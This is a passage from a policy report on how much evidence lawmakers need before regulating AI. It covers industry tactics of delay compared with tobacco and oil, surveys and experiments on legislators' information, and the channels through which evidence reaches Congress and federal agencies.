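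Researchers are another source of bias. They come from a handful of countries and may overlook, for instance, caste prejudice in India. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of the values in 100 prominent machine-learning papers, in which performance far outweighed user rights and ethical principles, and only 2% of the papers mentioned any potential negative effects. It also cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. That measure is crude because it counts one small award the same as a long career in industry.

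Most of these biases would hide harm, which supports the claim that a legislature relying only on existing evidence will neglect some problems. But some could exaggerate it, because a company may gain from publicity about how powerful its model is, and researchers who fear a catastrophe may choose tests that reflect that fear.

Casper and colleagues respond with 15 regulatory goals, all of them process rules that don't assume any particular risk. Governments would set up institutes to study AI and require developers to register frontier systems. Developers would document each system's basic details and intended behaviour, their own and independent risk assessments, and their plans for reducing risk. They would also document monitoring after release, security, computing power and shutdown procedures. Regulators would see all of this, and the public would see a redacted version. The remaining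 goals are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers, require incident reports and let courts compare a defendant's documents with its competitors'.

The scheme emphasizes documents because a company that can choose what to document has a reason to write down less. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since an opponent could use the record in court. A legal duty to document removes that choice, and a court that compares developers' records gives each developer a reason to match the most careful one. A company could still fill its reports with harmless generalities, so independent assessment matters a great deal to the scheme.

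Casper and colleagues scored six countries and the European Union on these goals in February 2025. Their marks add up as follows:

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Only proposed | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
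| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States met only one goal, which was to have a government AI institute. No jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessments, and none let courts compare developers' documents, so the measures best suited to catching meaningless paperwork were among the least common.

The scores are a rough guide. They give a labelling rule the same weight as a duty to report incidents, and they record whether a policy exists, not whether companies comply or officials read the reports. They also leave out US state laws, and several jurisdictions have since changed their rules.

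### The tobacco and fossil-fuel comparison

Casper and colleagues see some calls for more evidence as a familiar delaying tactic. They quote three unnamed sources and invite readers to guess which one is about AI. One is a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one is a 1990 paper against climate action, and one is a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, the California frontier AI bill that the governor then vetoed. The quotations sound alike, but this proves little, because someone who sincerely thought the evidence was thin would use much the same words. The case against the tobacco and oil companies rests instead on records of what they knew and did.

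By 1950 medical journals had linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954 the heads of the largest US tobacco companies and the public relations executive John W. Hill set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded the companies that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could use the funding to amplify sceptics. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012) argues that the industry created a scientific controversy when the evidence of harm was already compelling. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts that internal documents, which emerged through whistleblowers and lawsuits, showed the companies knew smoking was dangerous and nicotine addictive.

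Tobacco companies publicly demanded more science, but they also obstructed other people's research. While the US Environmental Protection Agency was preparing a risk assessment of second-hand smoke, Philip Morris began what it called a "sand in the gears" strategy. Landman and Glantz (2009) found that the strategy delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992.

The oil industry's record can be checked more exactly because its scientists made numerical forecasts. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications and found 16 temperature projections that ExxonMobil scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, about the same as in independent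 scientists' projections. In public, the company contradicted its own scientists' findings by exaggerating the uncertainty and disparaging climate models. It did not hide all of its science, since some of the projections appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Two of the three researchers disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can check the projections against the temperature record.

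In the 1950s doctors could already study smokers who had developed cancer, but nobody can yet study victims of an AI catastrophe. The comparison with smoking fits AI's near-term harms better, since they already have victims. Even so, these harms also meet demands for more proof. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who dismissed concern about AI discrimination, saying there had been no "massive evidence" of it.

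Casper and colleagues also do not cite an internal document in which an AI developer acknowledged a grave danger it denied in public. The lack of such a document is only mildly reassuring, because the tobacco companies' files took decades and many lawsuits to come out, and AI developers also hold most of the relevant data.

The largest difference from the tobacco companies is that some AI developers warn of the dangers and ask governments for rules. OpenAI's public warning about Astra is close to the opposite of what tobacco companies did. Hiscott accepts that this limits the analogy but offers a cynical explanation. She argues that by stressing the risks, company leaders can present themselves as the only people able to manage them, and gain influence over their own oversight. Even if she is right, these leaders are not manufacturing doubt about the danger. But a company can warn about AI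 in general and still fight a particular bill by claiming that its premises are unproven.

People ask for more evidence about AI for different reasons, and Casper and colleagues caution against treating them as a single camp. Casper and colleagues also have a fair complaint about the 2024 statement. Five of its 17 signatories, including a vice president at Meta and founders of AI companies, had company ties that it did not list. An update in October 2024 mentioned unlisted affiliations without naming them, while the *Science* paper lists its contributors' ties to companies. The statement should have disclosed these ties from the start, but the omission does not make its argument wrong, and the signatories were asking for transparency that would apply to companies like their own.

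### Telling inquiry from delay

People who ask for more evidence use the same words whatever their motives, and those motives are hard to see. It is better to check whether the request comes with a stated threshold, a deadline, money for the study and support for disclosure, all of which anyone can observe.

The newsletter Transformer argues that people who sincerely want evidence-based regulation should name the findings that would make them act, and that those who refuse may simply want no regulation. It bases this test on "if-then commitments", an idea that Holden Karnofsky and others developed. For example, if a model can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, its developer may deploy it only if a determined person would reliably fail to extract that advice. A legislature can write such a condition into law as a trigger clause, which brings a duty into force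 when a stated capability or event is observed. The condition must also be one that evidence could meet in time, unlike "proof of mass casualties", which is clear but can be met only after the disaster.

A deadline stops a study from running for years, but the study also needs a default, set in advance, for what happens if the results are still inconclusive on that date. Otherwise the legislature can respond by ordering another study.

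Funding for research is the sign of honest inquiry most likely to mislead, because tobacco companies paid for a great deal of it. It matters who chooses the questions and controls publication. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes, in which 95.1% of the studies without financial conflicts of interest found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those the tobacco industry funded. The two groups may have studied somewhat different questions, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Public money, or company money that an independent body distributes, is a better sign of honest inquiry.

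Support for disclosure is the hardest of the four to fake. A developer that calls the evidence insufficient often holds some of what is missing, so opposing every duty to share it would be the clearest warning of a delaying tactic. A developer can honestly object to a particular duty, for instance because publishing security details would help attackers, but it should then be willing to report to a regulator in confidence.

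By these signs, the 2024 statement looks much more like inquiry than delay. Bommasani and colleagues support transparency requirements and public investment in research, though they set no deadline and leave the thresholds to be set in the blueprint. The position of Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, looks less like inquiry. In the passage Casper and colleagues quote, he would keep the existing rules until "we understand the marginal risks" of AI, but he doesn't specify how much marginal risk would justify new ones. A legislator who repeats this argument should have to state that amount, or at least describe a finding that would justify new rules.

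### Agreement and the remaining dispute

The two groups of researchers agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both think that evidence about the gravest risks is incomplete, that industries have abused this kind of argument before, and that governments should act now to learn more. Both want disclosure, outside testing and monitoring after release. They differ somewhat on testing before release. The *Science* paper recommends incentives for it, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require it.

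They disagree mainly about rules that could stop a developer from releasing a system. Bommasani and colleagues want strong evidence before adopting such a rule. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can count against one, but do not think it has to be decisive. Many bills fall between process requirements and rules that could block a release. According to Transformer, SB 1047 would have required companies to write safety commitments and keep them, without dictating their content. Writing the commitments is a process requirement, but having to keep them could block a release. A lawmaker could therefore accept everything the two sides agree on and still not know how much evidence to demand for such a bill.

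## What lawmakers say they know and how they respond to information: surveys and field experiments

Many lawmakers say they do not understand AI. If this keeps them from acting, better information should change what they do. Political scientists have tested whether it does by surveying officials, and by giving information to randomly chosen legislators and comparing them with those who did not receive it.

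### Members of Congress in 2023

In May 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about the dangers of AI. Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, liked the idea of guardrails but said he didn't know what they would mean in practice. "Nobody knows, right?" he added, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve* (2023). Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, accepted that Congress lacked the expertise. That summer Jim Himes, a House Democrat, told Fox News that Congress did not understand AI "well enough right now to be promulgating regulation".

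These members described different problems. Hawley was unsure about the remedy. Himes wanted to break the subject into parts and find out where rules were urgent, which a committee could do in a few months. Nancy Mace, a Republican, said AI was hard to regulate because nobody could tell what would come next, and no study of existing systems would fully answer that. Tim Burchett, another Republican, joked about colleagues who still owned 8-track tape players, but he also doubted that AI needed regulation at all. Technical training would probably not have changed his vote, because his objection was that laws stifle growth.

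Dick Durbin, then the second-ranking Senate Democrat, told Bloomberg Government that Congress takes too much time and is reluctant to gather the resources for something so challenging.

Politicians risk little by admitting they don't understand AI, and the admission suits those who want to delay a bill as well as those who are really puzzled. Members' efforts to learn are slightly better evidence of real uncertainty. Don Beyer, a vice chair of the House AI Caucus, was taking a master's degree in machine learning, partly to inform Congress's work. House members were also advancing the AI Accountability Act, which asked the government to study AI accountability and report back in 2025.

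By 2026 some members knew enough, or felt they did, to write bills as detailed as Obernolte and Trahan's, but Speaker Johnson still said AI legislation could not be rushed.

### Local officials who feel uninformed and want rules anyway

Reporters choose whom to quote, so quotations cannot show how common the feeling is. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships. The survey received 524 complete responses in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, and 504 in spring 2023.

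The survey asked officials whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position. Across both waves, 30% said they would and just over half said they would not (the paper gives 52% in one place and 54% in another). Most had little reason to study the subject, since 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked about AI's effect on international conflict, and a fifth did so about inequality in their own community.

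Even so, the share of surveyed lawmakers who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

Across both waves, 64% of the officials wanted regulation and at least 52% felt uninformed. At least 16% must therefore have wanted regulation even though they felt uninformed about AI, and the true share is probably larger.

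The officials' growing support may come more from worry than from knowledge. In 2022 they were evenly split on whether AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be good or bad. A year later, 55% expected it to be bad and 22% good. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, but Hatz and colleagues accept that other events that year may have contributed. They surveyed a new sample in 2023, so the figures do not show whether individual officials changed their minds.

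Officials can easily agree that the government should regulate AI without committing to a definition, a threshold or a cost. Support varied more when the survey named specific policies. Stricter data privacy rules had 80% support and rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair had 72%, but only 52% favoured audits for bias in hiring systems. These were federal policies, which other people would have to write, so an official could reasonably feel unqualified to draft a rule and still want Congress to adopt one.

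Among local officials, Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar harms and benefits from AI, but Democrats consistently wanted more regulation. If the same is true of members of Congress, more evidence about AI's effects would leave much of their disagreement unresolved.

### State legislators and the arrival of party division

In December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited all 7,355 state legislators, who do write AI laws, to take a survey for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Only 129 legislative offices responded, a rate of about 2%. Of these, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The sample resembled the full population in tenure and in the share of women, but it was more Republican (65% of the sample against 54% of all state legislators). The respondents were probably also more interested in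 AI than those who ignored the survey.

The parties agreed less about means. Two-thirds of the Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of the Republicans. Most of the Republicans wanted looser oversight or self-regulation by industry. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. So lawmakers can divide by party even over a proposal to learn more, at least when it means hiring more experts for the government.

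Republicans and Democrats also differed on whom to listen to about AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to the federal government and international bodies. Academics had some appeal to both parties, which ranked them about equally on specific questions such as AI's social effects or its bearing on national security.

Jacobson and colleagues then read the hearings, speeches and votes behind AI laws in three states, including an Illinois law and its later amendment.

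| Law | What it does | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opens to the public all documents about the tools that assess whether to release a defendant before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Makes employers tell applicants, and get their consent, when AI reviews a video interview | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Makes employers that rely only on AI to choose whom to interview in person report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group of Republicans against |
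| Colorado, 2021 | Makes insurers test their own use of AI for discrimination and report on it | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Pauses purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, and sets up a working group | Democrats in favour, Republicans divided |

In Idaho the dispute was partly about missing evidence. The original bill required proof that a risk assessment tool was free of bias. A witness for the state's criminal defence lawyers called algorithmic bias a "theoretical potential problem" and said that the existing bail system's unfairness to poor defendants was real. The sponsor, a Republican, then changed his argument, saying that nobody could tell how much weight a tool gave to each factor, so the state should at least let people examine the tools. Legislators couldn't determine whether the tools were biased, so they dropped the requirement to prove fairness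 and kept the requirement to publish the information needed to assess it. The bill passed with no votes against it.

The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, helped draft the bill and testified for it. These companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which the tools make easier. Demands for transparency can therefore serve an industry's interests, just as demands for more research can.

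Disclosure requirements were less popular in Illinois once they concerned race. The 2021 amendment required employers only to report statistics and contained no penalties, but some legislators saw it as an unacceptable burden on small businesses. In Colorado, insurers and chambers of commerce opposed the 2021 insurance bill, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academic testified. A year later, six academics testified for the restrictions on facial recognition, and only two industry witnesses testified against them. Some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for this one. The academics may have persuaded them, or these Republicans may have felt freer to vote for a rule on public agencies than for one on private insurers.

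Jacobson and colleagues argue that uncertainty made early agreement easier. While nobody was sure what kind of problem AI was, legislators could treat it as a new question without an established party line. As proposals became more specific and became tied to existing disputes about race, policing and business, the parties returned to their usual positions.

This gives waiting a drawback that the economists' models leave out. In those models, next year's legislature differs only in having better information. In practice, it may also be less able to agree. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied only bills that became law and cannot say how often party division killed one. Early agreement may also have been shallow. In Illinois, one Democrat objected that a duty to notify applicants would do little about discrimination and would give employers an excuse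 to keep using AI.

### What gets a legislator's attention

Legislators who say they need expert advice may not read it. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to test this by emailing more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021.

Schiff and Schiff wrote six versions of the email and randomly assigned them to legislators' offices. Every version invited the legislator to a December webinar on AI. Apart from the invitation, the two control versions only described the think tank and linked to its website. The other four contained either a story or neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and focused on either economic and international competition or ethics. A competition story might describe the race between the United States and China, while an ethics story told of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly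 arrested because of facial recognition. Schiff and Schiff then tracked who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar and attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. Despite this difference, Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories work as well as expert information. The ethical and economic themes were also equally effective, regardless of party.

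Both percentages are relative to the control group's rate, so few extra offices may have responded. If, hypothetically, 5 in 100 control offices had responded, the rate would have been 6.4 in 100 with expert information and 6.7 in 100 with stories. Part of the increase may also come from the links themselves, since a fact sheet or a news story is more inviting than an organisation's website.

The fact sheets did not outperform the stories, which suggests that legislators' main need was not technical facts. But a story can also be evidence. Williams's arrest shows that facial recognition can lead to an innocent person being held in custody, though not how often this happens. A legislator who has no time to weigh studies might sensibly start with such a story.

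Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI responded more, which suggests that inexperience leads legislators to look for information. But well-staffed, full-time legislatures also responded more than those that meet for only a month or so each year. Schiff and Schiff note that the legislatures with the least access to information, and arguably the most need for it, are harder to reach.

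A click on a fact sheet doesn't show how a lawmaker will vote. An aide may have clicked, and an opponent of regulation can be as curious as a supporter. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about substance use, in which stories seemed to help get lawmakers to look. But Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. An advocate who judged those messages by clicks alone could miss the loss of support.

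### What changes a legislator's position

The best test of whether information changes lawmakers' positions is an experiment on bills about military veterans, reported in Zelizer's *Legislating while Learning* (2018). He ran it in the lower house of an unnamed Southern state. He worked for the chamber's Veterans Caucus as an unpaid intern and briefed lawmakers himself, as he recounts in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022).

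Zelizer prepared one-page reports on 16 real bills. He met with each of 76 legislators for about 15 minutes and explained four of the bills, chosen at random. He covered the problem, the existing law, the proposed change and the cost, but left out what party leaders or interest groups thought. He then checked which bills each legislator cosponsored, or publicly signed on to support. The bills he had not explained to a legislator served as a comparison.

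Legislators cosponsored 8.1% of the bills he had not explained to them and 13.5% of those he had. That is an increase of more than 60%, or about one extra cosponsor for every 20 times he explained a bill. The effect was about as large for bills that reached the floor, where everyone would have noticed them, so it did not come merely from reminding legislators that a bill existed. Even so, legislators declined to cosponsor more than 86% of the bills he explained, which suggests that lack of information was holding back some support but was usually not the only obstacle.

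Information could also reduce support. Zelizer's briefings revealed a serious drafting error in one bill. About 78% of unbriefed legislators cosponsored that bill and 93% voted for it, while both figures were roughly 16 percentage points lower among those he had briefed. Zelizer finds it reassuring that legislators cared whether a bill was well made. But the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some legislators may have been acting on outdated information. This could happen often with AI, because a briefing can describe a model that developers have already replaced. These results come from only one bill, though, and Zelizer singled it out after the fact.

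The briefings increased cosponsorship mostly among legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills. Among legislators with an average level of agreement with the sponsor, a briefing raised cosponsorship from about 5% to 11%, but it made little difference among those with low agreement. The briefings therefore widened the gap between supporters and sceptics. In another of Zelizer's experiments, legislators discussed bills as a group, and support rose most among members of the party opposite to the sponsor's, though he isn't sure why. If the result holds elsewhere, group discussion may help a divided legislature more than private briefings do.

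In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) also links delay to a lack of information. He argues that some legislators hold back from taking a position because they lack information, and that cautious ones may put off approving a bill for the same reason. This is about the closest the experiments come to showing that a lack of information causes delay, but it is still inferred from who signed a bill, not from when the bill passed.

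In one of his examples, a state scholarship stopped paying once students reached a limit on course credits, and students in military training reached it early because of their extra courses. A bill to exempt those courses appealed to supporters of both education and the military. Legislators understood the problem and the remedy well enough, but the bill failed, probably because it would have cost the state at least $200,000 a year when the budget was tight.

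### Who provides the information

Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, concludes that changing one legislator's mind can lead others to follow. When he repeated his experiment in 2016, he also tracked legislators who shared an office suite with someone he had briefed. He told the Niskanen Center that, across both years, the effect on these neighbours was about 60% as large as the effect of a briefing. A few well-informed members could therefore matter a great deal on an obscure bill. Zelizer expects the effect to be much smaller on prominent, contested issues, where legislators already have better information.

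The effect of information can depend on who delivers it. In the 2016 experiment, a legislative staffer briefed some legislators, and a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran with good connections in the legislature, gave others the same information. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, report that the staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 4 percentage points after adjusting for differences between the bills. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect, but he was assigned only 24 legislators, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

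Three more experiments tested professional lobbyists for colleges in a Northern state and also found no effect. They are weaker evidence because the lobbyists sent their material by email or post and the researchers measured success by whether legislators tweeted their support. In the last experiment, no legislators tweeted support, whether or not they were sent the lobbyist's message. Camp and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which lobbying a legislator's staff was effective over dinner but not in the capitol building, which suggests that something other than the information persuaded them.

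If legislators discount what interested parties tell them, even an accurate briefing from an AI developer may change few positions, and the same facts might change more if they came from the legislature's own technical advisers. However, the survey by Jacobson and colleagues found that Republicans wanted to hear from companies about AI, so some Republicans may be more receptive than the legislators in these experiments.

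Veterans' bills are also an easy subject because they are popular, rarely divide the parties and seldom attract organised opposition. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on an issue as prominent as Obamacare. AI was still fairly obscure when state legislators received their emails in 2021, but by 2026 party leaders had taken public positions on it, so a briefing would probably have less effect now.

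None of these experiments measured how long a bill took to become law. To test whether information affects that time, a researcher would have to give information to some legislatures but not others, then follow their bills for several sessions. The states would provide at most 50 cases, and Congress would be a single case with nothing to compare it to.

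## Who supplies lawmakers and regulators with evidence: the documentary record

If legislators discount some sources more than others, it matters who brings them technical information and who decides what to leave out. Hearing transcripts, committee reports and public comments document part of this, but private meetings leave much less of a record.

In the United States, information about AI reaches lawmakers and regulators mainly through six channels.

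| Channel | Who chooses the supplier | Who controls what comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Committee hearings | Mostly the committee chair | The witness, unless the committee uses its subpoena power |
| Lobbying and private briefings | Usually the company or group that asks for the meeting | The lobbyist, who must report clients, spending and issues but not what was said |
| Congress's own research services | Congress | The services, though they depend on others for data about private AI systems |
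| Seconded scientists | A fellowship programme and the office that takes the scientist | The office |
| Government testing bodies | The executive branch | The developer, which decides what access to give, and the agency, which decides what to publish |
| Public comments to federal agencies | Anyone who wants to comment | The commenter |

In all of these channels, a developer can usually withhold an unwelcome test result. A committee could force disclosure with a subpoena, but its staff would first need to know what to ask for.

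### Who testifies

Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, compiled records of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. About a quarter came from federal agencies. Think tanks and universities supplied 8.5%, corporations 8.9% and trade associations 6.5%. The committee chair makes the final decision on invitations, although the minority party may call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing.

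House committees invited relatively more officials, researchers and companies to hearings that were not about a specific bill. When they had a bill to consider, they invited relatively more unions, trade associations and membership groups, which could tell them how affected people would react. A chair who says that Congress is still learning about AI can therefore be expected to hold hearings without a bill and invite many researchers and officials.

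Party interests also affect whom committees hear. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of witnesses from federal agencies fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rose by about 2 points. Yet agency officials, along with researchers, used the most analytical language of any witnesses. Ban and colleagues measured this by counting keywords, so they cannot say whether the analysis was right. Still, it seems that committees sometimes give up expertise to avoid hearing from the other party's administration.

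The closest study of witnesses on AI is Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyses six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Of the 21 witnesses she lists, she classes eight purely as industry, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Another five had some present or past tie to the industry, including the academic Yoshua Bengio and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who testified at a hearing for insiders. These counts support a weaker claim than her statement that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Nobody on the list spoke for a trade union or a consumer group.

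Leach also argues that senators took over the industry's ideas and dropped its qualifications. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but added that current systems could not do so. At the second, Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". That order fits her argument. In another of her examples, an Nvidia executive and Senator Cory Booker both said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker said it two hearings before the executive did, which doesn't fit. Such phrases were common in 2023, and a transcript can't show where a senator picked one up.

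Lawmakers also meet companies without a full transcript, as in the closed Senate AI Insight Forums. A press report posted by the Office of Rep. Min describes an informal gathering on AI at which Eric Burlison, a Republican, praised a panelist's company for automating its factories and later asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms. A member who wants a company's investment is not well placed to question it about its failures.

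### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own technology advisers. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study emerging technologies and explain the likely effects of different policies. A board of senators and representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Committees could request studies, but individual members could not. Its staff also helped committees find scientists and understand disagreements among experts.

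Committees varied greatly in how much they used the office. According to Ban and colleagues, the House Small Business Committee requested one report between 1990 and 1995, while the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee requested 55.

Republicans won the House in the 1994 elections on a promise to shrink the government, and they started with Congress. In 1995 they cut committee staff and stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Critics had complained that the office's reports took too long and that other bodies could do the work. The saving was small, since the OTA cost roughly $20 million a year. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it again.

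Ban and colleagues found that after the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed, the two House committees that had relied on it most invited fewer researchers to testify than would be expected from changes in the other House committees. Relative to that comparison, the drop was at least 24%, from an average of about 7% of witnesses, and it lasted several years. The two committees might have been expected to invite more outside experts to replace the advisers they had lost.

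This is the best evidence that a legislature needs its own experts to make use of outside ones. But it comes from only two committees, and their new chairs may have been less interested in research for other reasons. The general staff cuts are a less likely explanation, because they also affected the comparison committees.

Two older agencies now cover parts of the OTA's work. The Congressional Research Service answers questions from members and their staff, often in confidence, and writes background reports and legal analysis without recommending policy. The Government Accountability Office mainly audits federal programmes, but in 2019 it set up a science and technology assessment team, which is the OTA's closest successor and has since studied generative AI, including its effects on people and the environment.

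Both can explain a bill or summarise research on short notice or at length, but neither has a general right to inspect a private developer's models. The Government Accountability Office has access mainly to federal agencies' records, so it can find out how the government uses AI more easily than what an unreleased frontier model can do.

### A computer scientist in a Senate office

Congress also brings in scientists as temporary advisers. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) recounts her year as AI adviser to Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. She had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory from 2003 to 2022, partly on machine learning for space exploration. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which places scientists in government, recruited her for a "rapid response" group of six AI fellows. She interviewed on August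 15, 2023, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on August 30.

Her job was to analyse AI bills, suggest new ones and look for supporters in both parties. She also met companies, constituents and federal agencies, and trained the office's staff to use AI. She handled bills on NASA, commercial space and aviation as well, so AI took up only part of her time.

One of the ideas she worked on became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which Kelly and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced in July 2024. It would have the commerce secretary draw up a national strategy and run a public campaign to teach people what AI can and cannot do, but it would impose no rules on developers. It had not become law by May 2025, when its sponsors reintroduced it combined with another education bill. Wagstaff lists several laws from the 2023–2024 Congress that mention AI, including one on a pilot programme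 for aerial refuelling, and concludes that none regulated AI.

Wagstaff describes Congress as "hungry for technical expertise". As evidence, she says the association had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings. She was encouraging other scientists to get involved, so she had a reason to stress the demand. But an opening is a better sign of demand than a politician's remark about needing to learn, because an office has to provide a desk and work for whoever fills it.

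A fellow answers to the office, which decides whether to use the fellow's advice. The fellowship programme influences who is available, and people with AI expertise have often worked for AI companies. Two of the six fellows in Wagstaff's group listed Google, Microsoft or Meta in their backgrounds. Fellows with this experience can help an office question a company's claims, but they may also bring the company's assumptions. Fellows usually leave after a year or two, and the office then has to start again with someone new.

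### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can evaluate the capabilities of an unreleased model if the developer agrees, which none of these advisers can normally do. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the department renamed it in June 2025.

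The department made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. It also asked the centre to evaluate national security risks, especially in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign models. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could do without the company's help because the models are open-weight. For a closed American model, the centre relies on voluntary agreements, so the developer has a say in what the centre tests and when.

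Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute in its 2024 spending law. Testing a model costs much less than building one, but with that budget the institute still has to choose which systems and dangers to examine.

CAISI is also a less direct source for Congress than the OTA was. It answers to the commerce secretary, and a committee cannot simply order a study from it. Members can ask its officials to testify, but Ban and colleagues' findings suggest they will do so less often when the other party holds the White House. Some lawmakers want to give the centre new powers. Wagstaff notes that Congress also provided for another team to assess AI models, through the defence authorisation law for 2026, and that the team's results will go first to the military.

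### What 2,664 public comments cited

Federal agencies regularly ask the public for information about AI, and the replies are the fullest written record of the evidence different groups choose to offer. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments from 40 dockets, the files agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. They chose dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report.

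The study began with 13,698 comments and excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. It also excluded near-identical comments from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664. The study therefore describes organised and fairly committed commenters better than it describes the public.

Tran and colleagues then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract each citation and the sentence that contained it, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They checked the results against 101 comments in which they had marked the citations by hand. About 80% of what the model extracted matched their marks, and it extracted between 81% and 90% of what they had marked, depending on the kind of item. They sorted the sources with fixed rules, such as treating a ".gov" address as a government source, and used another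 model and manual checks for the rest. They counted 26,540 citations, of which 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government sources and 6% to legal sources.

Long comments contain more citations, so raw counts would favour groups that write at length. The researchers adjusted for this with a regression of the form

log(expected citations) = 1.389 + b + 1.261 × (log words − average log words) + organisation effect + docket effect

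The value of b depends on the type of commenter and is zero for businesses. For universities it is 0.876, so a university cites about 2.4 times (e^0.876) as many sources as a business in a comment of the same length. The last two terms adjust for organisations that always cite heavily and for dockets where comments tend to cite more sources.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business, at equal length | 95% confidence interval | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
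|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | – | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 |

The gap is largest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies describe their own position and leave the legal case to their associations. If so, the figure for businesses alone understates how much evidence industry puts forward.

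The comments give little support to some scholars' worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues also see a conflict between the industry's thin citations and its calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a possible delaying tactic.

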